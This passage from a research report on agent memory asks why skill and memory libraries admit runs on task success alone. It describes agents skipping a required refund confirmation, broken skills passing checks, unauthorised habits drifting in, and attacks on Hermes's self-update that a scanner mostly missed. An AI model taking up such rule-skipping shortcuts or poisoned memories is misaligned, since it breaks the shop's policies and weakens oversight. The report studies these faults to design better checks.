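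The researchers tried several ways to make the comparison fairer to memory. Giving the memory systems the shortened pages on the shopping site didn't close the gap. When they raised the limits to 15 steps for the memory systems and 20 for the plain agent, the plain agent still led across three sites with Qwen, scoring 48.6% to Agent Skill Induction's 47.4% and using 27% fewer tokens. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks, ReasoningBank tied with the plain agent at 55.6% but used about 10% more tokens.

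Memory also slows down a series of tasks, because an agent that learns from each task has to finish it before starting the next, while an agent without memory can work on many at once. If a website crashes during one task, the team can't just rerun that task later, because the agent will have done the tasks in between without what it would have learned.

The three systems admitted many bad entries, so these results don't show that well-checked memory is a waste. On the shopping site, about half of the workflows that Agent Workflow Memory extracted came from failed runs that its judge had passed. Agent Skill Induction tests each new function by having the agent redo the task with it and checking whether the task succeeds. With GPT-5.4 mini, 72% of the functions tested on the same site failed on the first call, but in over half of those cases the agent finished the task another way, so the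 broken function passed the test and was saved.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that better admission and maintenance can change the outcome. With GPT-5.6 Sol, raising the plain agent's limit from 30 steps to 50 improved its WebArena score by 0.9 points, while Hippo improved it by 8.7. However, Hippo learned from eight attempts per task and had access to the official results. WebArena tasks are mostly self-contained, so they offer fewer chances to reuse what was learned than a service that handles the same few requests for years.

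Auditing web runs could be expensive. The budget study estimates that a judge would need hundreds of thousands of tokens to read every page from a ten-step task on a content-heavy site, more than the agent would use to do the task.

### Filtering candidate skills

A system can also limit its overhead by saving fewer entries. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that cuts each successful run into overlapping segments of two to five steps and treats every segment as a possible skill. An average run produced 25.4 segments. A language model judged which ones would be reusable and wrote them as code, which left 8.8. The system then reran the task with each new skill in place of the original actions and kept the skill if a model judged that the task still succeeded, which left 4.3.

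With GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded on 37.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 28.1% without skills. It used a saved skill in 31–56% of its steps, depending on the site, which means many of the entries were useful. On three of the sites, it made 9.4 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 for Agent Skill Induction, and took 57% longer, partly because it chose skills afresh at every step. The experiments didn't test the agent without the filters, so the filters' contribution to the gain is unknown. The agent without skills also didn't get a larger budget to match.

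Both filters test whether a skill is useful, without checking whether it follows the rules. A segment from run B that calculates a refund and pays it would pass both, because it is reusable and the task would still succeed when the system ran it again.

### When an attempt is not an achievement

The clearest evidence of when it is worth checking before saving comes from a robotics experiment. In *AGM*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a simple memory of its progress through a task. In one version, the memory moved to the next step only after cameras and sensors confirmed that the last one had worked, while in another it moved on after every attempt. This memory lasts for a single task, so it isn't a library for later agents, but the same question about what to record applies.

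The robot had to do each task a set number of times and then press a button. These are its success rates over 50 simulated trials, averaged over two runs for the version with checks.

| Progress memory | Put a cube on a target | Put cubes in a bin |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after a confirmed success | 100% | 84% |
| Updated after every attempt | 32% | 82% |
| None | 36% | 40% |

In the target task, the robot sometimes missed the cube or dropped it. A memory that counted those attempts made the robot stop too early, and the robot did no better than it did with no memory. In the bin task, a cube released over the bin nearly always went in, so counting attempts worked almost as well as counting successes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of checking is proportional to how often attempts fail.

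False rejections can cancel out the benefit. When Gao and colleagues made the bin check as strict as the target check, success fell from 84% to 74%. The robot had put the cube in the bin, but the check rejected the drop, so the memory stayed on a step that was already complete.

### A break-even rule

The same reasoning applies to a gate on an agent's memory. For a successful run that the system is about to save, let:

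- p be the chance that the run is faulty
- r be the share of faulty runs that the check rejects
- f be the share of clean runs that it rejects by mistake
- k be the number of times later agents can be expected to reuse the entry
- h be the net harm each time an agent reuses a faulty entry, compared with having no entry
- b be the benefit each time an agent reuses a clean one
- c be the cost of the check

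Without a check, the expected harm from saving the run is p·k·h. The check prevents a share r of that harm. In return, the team pays c and loses the benefit of the clean entries that the check rejects, which is (1 − p)·f·k·b on average. The check therefore pays when

p·r·k·h > c + (1 − p)·f·k·b

Moving the terms that contain k to one side gives

k × [p·r·h − (1 − p)·f·b] > c

The bracketed term is the value of the check per reuse. If it is negative, the check loses more by rejecting good entries than it saves by rejecting bad ones, and more reuse increases the loss.

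Im's results show how much accuracy matters. Suppose that 27% of successes are corrupt, the lowest share Cao and colleagues found, and that Im's rejection rates apply to them. For the coded rule, the bracket is positive if the harm from a faulty entry is at least a tenth of the benefit from a clean one, per reuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy, the harm has to be about twice the benefit, even if the model costs nothing to run.

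### A refund skill and a forgotten note

Suppose again that 27% of successes are corrupt, and that a check rejects 80% of those and 5% of clean ones. A clean entry saves the shop $0.10 each time an agent uses it, and a faulty one costs $1. The value of the check per reuse is then

0.27 × 0.80 × $1 − 0.73 × 0.05 × $0.10 ≈ $0.21

At AgentPex's price, an automatic check costs $0.019, while a ten-minute human review at $30 an hour costs $5. For simplicity, we assume both are equally accurate.

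| Entry | Expected reuses | Value before the cost of checking | Automatic check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note with a 1 in 20 chance of being used once | 0.05 | $0.01 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Refund skill used by one agent | 10 | $2.12 | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Same skill shared by 20 agents | 200 | $42 | Pays | Pays |

Ten reuses is realistic. On WebArena, Hippo made 369 calls to write lessons, and 3,750 later attempts received a memory, or about ten per call. But Hippo attempts each task eight times, so ten attempts cover only slightly more than one new task.

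A coded rule takes almost no compute to run, so it can be worth using even for the note, as long as it rejects few good entries. Human review is worth doing for the shared skill only if the reviewer reads closely enough to notice what is missing.

The rule leaves out two effects. A fault that spreads through copied runs is reused more than k times. On the other hand, rejecting a clean run does little harm if another clean run of the same task arrives the next day.

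### The harm from each reuse

The result depends most on h, the cost to the shop each time a faulty entry is reused. If h is one cent instead of $1, the bracket is negative and the check never pays for itself. If h is $100, checking the refund skill for a single agent is worth about $216, and human review easily pays for itself. Cao and colleagues' estimates of the corrupt share vary much less, with the highest only about three times the lowest.

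For a corrupt success, h has three parts:

h = (increase in the chance of the fault) × (cost of the fault) − (help the entry still gives)

For example, if retrieving run B makes an agent 20 percentage points more likely to skip confirmation, and each skipped confirmation costs the shop $5 in complaints and staff time, the expected damage is $1. Run B also shows how to calculate the refund correctly, which might save $0.10 and bring h down to $0.90. If the help were worth more than the damage, h would be negative, and the shop would lose money by rejecting the run.

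Some evidence bears on the first part. The 20 points match the effect of a wrong lesson in Zhu and colleagues' retail tests, but copying in Hu and colleagues' coding tests varied greatly between models. Neither experiment used ordinary corrupt successes, and no study found so far has estimated the cost of the faults that agents copy.

The benefit of good entries is easier to measure, because benchmarks already count completed tasks. In Song and colleagues' tests, lessons from tasks the agent had mostly solved raised success on later tasks by an average of 23 points. A team that compares gates only by success rate will therefore count the clean entries a gate loses, but may not count the skipped confirmations it prevents.

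### Checking later, when reuse is more likely

A team could apply coded rules to every new entry when a run ends and save the model-based check until an agent first retrieves the entry. For the note in the example, this would cut the expected cost of the automatic check from $0.019 to about $0.001, which is less than the check is worth. The system would have to keep the original trajectory until the check runs. It could also leave the entry out of the first task that calls for it and check it in the background, so the customer doesn't have to wait.

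Human review makes the most sense just before a skill moves from one agent's memory to a shared library. In the example, sharing the skill raises its expected reuses from 10 to 200, while the review still costs $5. By then, the shop may also have records of several uses of the skill, so the reviewer would have more evidence than the run that produced it.

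## Do systems in use still save on outcome alone, and is efficiency the reason?

With the values assumed for the refund skill, an automatic check costing two cents paid for itself even when only one agent used the skill. If builders still leave such checks out, cost may not be the reason. There is much less evidence about why builders chose what their systems save than about what the systems save.

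### Admission in research skill libraries

In the survey of skill libraries covering papers up to 31 May 2026, Li treats admission as the most important boundary in a library's lifecycle. Language models can easily write plausible skills, so a library improves only if its admission check selects the good ones. Li lists the kind of check available in each of 35 representative systems.

| Admission check | Systems |
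|---|---|
| Unit tests | 3 |
| Environment reward | 1 |
| Rollouts (trial runs), one of them with a teacher model | 3 |
| Judge with a rubric | 2 |
| Indirect | 7 |
| None | 2 |
| Other | 17 |

For written lessons, "indirect" means that nobody tests the lesson itself, and the only evidence for it is whether later tasks go well. Three of the systems under "other" use a benchmark's verifier, held-out tasks or validation scores. If these are counted with the systems that use tests, rewards, rollouts or indirect checks, 17 of the 35 systems have a check that depends on task outcomes.

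Only one label, "trace evidence" for a system called ABSTRAL, refers directly to the record of a run. The two rubric judges and five checks with names such as "evidence gate" and "graph audit" might also examine the process. So between one and eight of the 35 systems may examine process. None of the labels refers to permission or a written policy.

The labels are coarse. For example, Li lists Voyager under unit tests, although GPT-4 judged whether each program had worked. The table is a selection from 124 papers, meant to illustrate the different senses of "skill", and it leaves out Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. It is good evidence that outcome checks are common in research, but it doesn't show what share of systems in use rely on them.

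### Saving everything, successes or verified successes

People often describe quite different write policies as "saving experience". The refund runs show how they differ.

| Write policy | What gets in | Run B, no confirmation | Run D, wrong amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | Any finished run | Saved | Saved |
| Save successes | Runs that the agent or another model thinks succeeded | Probably saved | Saved if the model misses the fee |
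| Save verified successes | Runs whose result an outside check confirms | Saved | Rejected |

Saving everything isn't an outcome-only gate at all, because it has no gate.

*Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a bank of 623 past runs from WebArena, WorkArena and AppWorld. It saved a run only if the environment's checker had accepted the final state. The records include any detours and failed attempts the agent made on the way.

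A system can also seem to save everything when someone has already removed the failures. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that writes up every run it receives, without a gate. In the experiments, however, those runs came from a benchmark's pool of 300 solved tasks.

Other systems keep failed runs as well as successful ones and use the outcome to sort them. *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) describes an agent that keeps every episode with a valid response, then draws strategies from successes, corrective rules from failures, and comparative skills from pairs of runs. Like ExpeL, it still labels runs by outcome.

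### What current products document

The makers of two widely used coding agents describe automatic memories that don't depend on whether a task succeeded. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes "auto memory" as notes Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Claude reads the notes at the start of later conversations, but treats them as context and may not always follow them. If a rule must hold whatever Claude decides, Anthropic tells users to set up a hook, which is code that can block a tool call before it runs.

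A memory based on corrections can record faults that an outcome-only gate misses, but only if somebody notices them. If a manager tells the agent that it should have asked the customer before paying a refund, the agent can save that lesson even though the refund was correct.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it turns past conversations into local files that record preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. It skips active and very short sessions and removes secrets from what it writes. The documented conditions for saving don't include whether the task succeeded.

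*Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026), by an independent developer, describes a small model that summarises each idle conversation and an agent that later merges the summaries into a file for future sessions. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) gives settings that select conversations idle for at least six hours and no more than 30 days old. These settings test timing and age, so a conversation in which the agent broke a rule would qualify as easily as any other.

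One optional Codex setting does consider how the agent worked. It keeps a conversation out of memory if the agent used web search or certain outside tools. This is probably meant to keep out untrusted text, but it would also exclude many good runs. By contrast, OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a Codex feature that builds memories from what appears on the user's screen, which is close to saving everything.

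Hermes, an open-source personal agent, comes closer to saving on outcome alone. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* documentation, the agent creates skills from experience and prompts itself to save what it learns. Elsewhere, Nous Research writes that the agent creates skills "when it solves hard problems". A copy of the documentation on Mintlify adds that Hermes may offer to save its approach after a complex task if it judges the solution novel enough. The agent therefore decides both whether it has solved the problem and whether the solution is worth keeping.

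Less authoritative sources add some details. The secondary site gmagazine reports that five or more tool calls can trigger Hermes to write a skill, and that by default it doesn't ask for approval. CodeCut, which tried the feature, describes a separate Curator that stops the library from growing unchecked. This tidying wouldn't necessarily reveal that a skill skips a required step.

Hermes has a security scanner, but it seems to cover this route badly. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes's self-update process, and the scanner blocked one. The attacks used malicious content, which a security scanner ought to find more easily than a correct refund made without a confirmation.

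Zep Agent Skills requires stronger evidence, since only verified successes can support a step. Zep and Hermes both tie new skills to success, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic describe memories that can come from any suitable conversation. Current systems therefore don't all save on outcome alone. Many research libraries and some products do, but the two big coding agents seem to apply neither an outcome test nor a general process test.

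### The reasons designers give

Few designers explain why they check only the result, and those who do mostly cite the signal available to them. *AdaMEM* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent advice from memory during a task. Its designers select advice as a good training example only if the run succeeded and the advice changed the agent's next action. They say they use the final result in place of labels on each step.

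This filter could favour a shortcut. Suppose an agent would ask the customer to confirm a refund, but when advised to "pay once the amount is known", it pays immediately. The refund is correct and the advice changed the action, so the example passes both tests. The filter would attribute the success to the advice, even though the advice only made the agent skip a required step.

*InfoMem* (2026) relies on successes because of the quality of the evidence, not efficiency. It trains agents to keep useful notes while they read long documents, and it rewards the content of the notes only when the final answer is right. A failed run could have good notes but a bad answer, so its designers consider successful runs a more stable signal.

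Efficiency appears more clearly in *PEAM* (2026), which describes a Minecraft agent that moves selected skills from its library into extra trained weights. It scores each skill s as

PV(s) = w₁U_cost + w₂U_stab − w₃P_redun − w₄R_forget

U_cost is the expected frequency of future calls multiplied by the length of the code, so it favours skills that would otherwise take up a lot of context. P_redun penalises overlap with skills already moved, R_forget penalises the risk of forgetting, and the four w's are weights. U_stab rewards reliable success:

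U_stab = success rate × (1 − variance in success across contexts)

A refund skill that always pays the right amount and never asks for confirmation has a success rate of 1 and a variance of 0, so its U_stab is 1, the highest possible value. The score accounts for efficiency, but the gain comes from later runs using fewer resources, not from leaving out a check.

OpenAI says Codex can skip a round of memory writing when the user is close to a usage limit, so that it doesn't use up the remaining allowance. The threshold in the settings Vaughan lists is 25%. Vaughan also cites a Chronicle user who found that 572 background summaries had used 16% of a five-hour allowance. Usage limits help explain when Codex writes memories, but not why it has no check on how the agent worked.

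Saving space can also make a process check harder. REM cuts each transcript to about a fifteenth of its length before summarising it, mainly by dropping what the tools returned. If a shop shortened its refund agent's transcripts this way, an auditor could see that the agent checked whether an order was eligible, but not the result.

### Are outcome checks really the cheap option?

Many research systems use resource-intensive gates, which suggests that their builders don't choose gates mainly for efficiency. Li rates the resources needed per skill as high for tests and trial runs, medium for language-model judges, and low for waiting to see whether a skill proves useful. For example, EvoSkill selects skills by their performance on held-out tasks, which requires running the agent again.

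Process checks needn't add much to the cost of running an agent. AgentPex cost about 2 cents a run, while one attempt at a web task cost about 24 cents in separate tests by Song and colleagues. Coded rules cost even less than AgentPex.

The labour of writing and testing the rules has not been measured, so efficiency could still matter to builders even though the rules need little computation.

### Other explanations for outcome-only writing

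A ready-made pass signal explains the pattern better. WebArena, AppWorld and programming benchmarks come with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, so researchers can use its result without designing their own check. Li makes the related point that researchers who work on code skills can use stronger gates because programming benchmarks can run and test a solution. A personal assistant has no such program for most user requests, and the memories that OpenAI and Anthropic describe don't depend on one.

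Benchmarks also reward builders for little besides task success. Li finds that the default measure is still the success rate at the end of training or library construction. Li, Wang and colleagues tested reuse on 2,391 tasks but acknowledge that they did not measure whether reused runs caused policy violations or irreversible side effects.

Li, Wang and colleagues found a fault that the benchmark could detect. When many of a task's details had changed, agents that received the full old run repeated an outdated value, such as a file's previous recipient, on 46.9% of tasks. This error usually makes the new task fail, so a researcher trying to raise the score has a reason to fix it. They replaced the old run with a short note that described the procedure and listed the details the agent must look up again, which cut such errors to 10.9%.

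In many domains, nobody has written down how the work should be done. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot whose gate checks safety and efficiency as well as success, with limits on gripper force, path length and task time. Its designers chose the limits for two tasks, both putting bananas in containers, and warn that they don't apply everywhere. A general-purpose agent would need similar standards for every kind of job. But a lack of written standards can't explain the lack of policy checks in customer service, where τ-bench supplies a written policy for each domain.

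Builders may also not expect successful runs to do harm, though the evidence for this is weak. If a paper doesn't mention corrupt successes, they may have been overlooked or left for later. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in checked-in documents, not only in memories. This advice suggests the company knows memories can be unreliable, but doesn't show whether it considered a memory drawn from a successful run that broke a rule.

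### Process checks that raise task success

Some designers have added process checks hoping to improve performance. Hippo's judge checks whether a run succeeded by luck, and removing the judge lowered success on web tasks. Sun and colleagues also screen runs for meaningful reasoning. If these checks make agents more successful, efficiency is a reason to use them, because a failed task wastes far more computation than a check uses.

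Two recent filters for training data go further in this direction. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps a run only if the result is correct and its average process score is at least 0.65. It argues that outcome filters can't separate principled reasoning from lucky success. But an average, like a weighted gate, can hide a serious fault. A run with nine turns at 0.9 and an unconfirmed payment at 0 still averages 0.81, which is above the threshold.

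The judge in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reads each run without seeing whether it succeeded, so a good result can't bias its assessment. It accepts mistakes that the agent corrects, but rejects runs whose main solution relies on a prohibited shortcut or whose wrong assumptions persist throughout. Neither filter controls an agent's memory, but both show that designers will do the extra work of checking the process when they expect bad examples to make a model worse.

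The strongest results in Li's survey support stricter admission checks in general, rather than process checks in particular. In CoEvoSkills, removing a model that stands in for the hidden tests cut the pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%. That model checks whether a skill helps the agent pass, so the drop is evidence for checking usefulness carefully.

This pattern fits the benchmark explanation well. Builders have added checks for luck, bad reasoning and shortcuts that won't work next time, all of which can lower later scores. Checks for faults that usually don't lower a score, such as skipping a confirmation, are much rarer.

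### What happens when reward decides what stays

Two safety surveys from 2026 treat retention by usefulness as a risk in its own right. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that chooses among memory updates using an estimate of each update's usefulness, û, and the evidence that the update is permitted, c. An outcome-only gate uses only û. An agent that repeatedly chooses updates this way may gradually collect habits that work but that nobody authorised. They present this as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

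They also separate keeping a record from promoting it to a general rule. Promotion is safe only if four conditions hold:

- The new role is authorised.
- The safety conditions attached to the original still apply in the new setting.
- The system hasn't discarded evidence against the update.
- Someone can trace the new rule back to its source.

Under this test, the shop could keep run B as a record of one refund but couldn't turn it into a refund skill. With an outcome-only gate, the run's success is enough both to save it and to justify reusing it.

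Lin and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if a fitness signal, such as a reward or a critique, guides its changes. ExpeL and Voyager meet this definition, but an agent that saves every interaction does not. They warn of a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that enters a library and proves useful stays there through later rounds of learning.

A faulty memory may not stay in a system that deletes entries, but deleting the least-used ones wouldn't help much. In the settings that Vaughan describes, Codex leaves memories out of its merged summaries after they have gone unused for 30 days. That rule would never exclude a faulty refund memory that agents consulted every day.

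### How far does efficiency explain the choice?

Direct evidence shows that resource demands affect how often systems write memories and which skills they keep readily available. The claim that builders check only outcomes because process checks take more resources is still an inference, since none of the designers discussed here gives that reason. It is most plausible for long web runs, which take many resources to audit, and for teams that would have to write rules from scratch, and least plausible where a written policy already exists and ordinary code could check much of it.

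The explanation based on pass signals and benchmarks has somewhat better support, because *AdaMEM* and *InfoMem* state part of it and it accounts for which process checks builders have adopted. It is still mostly an interpretation of what people built. A direct test would be to give memory researchers a free, ready-made policy checker for τ-bench and see how many use it when the leaderboard counts only completed tasks. If few did, efficiency would be very unlikely to be the reason systems save on outcome alone.
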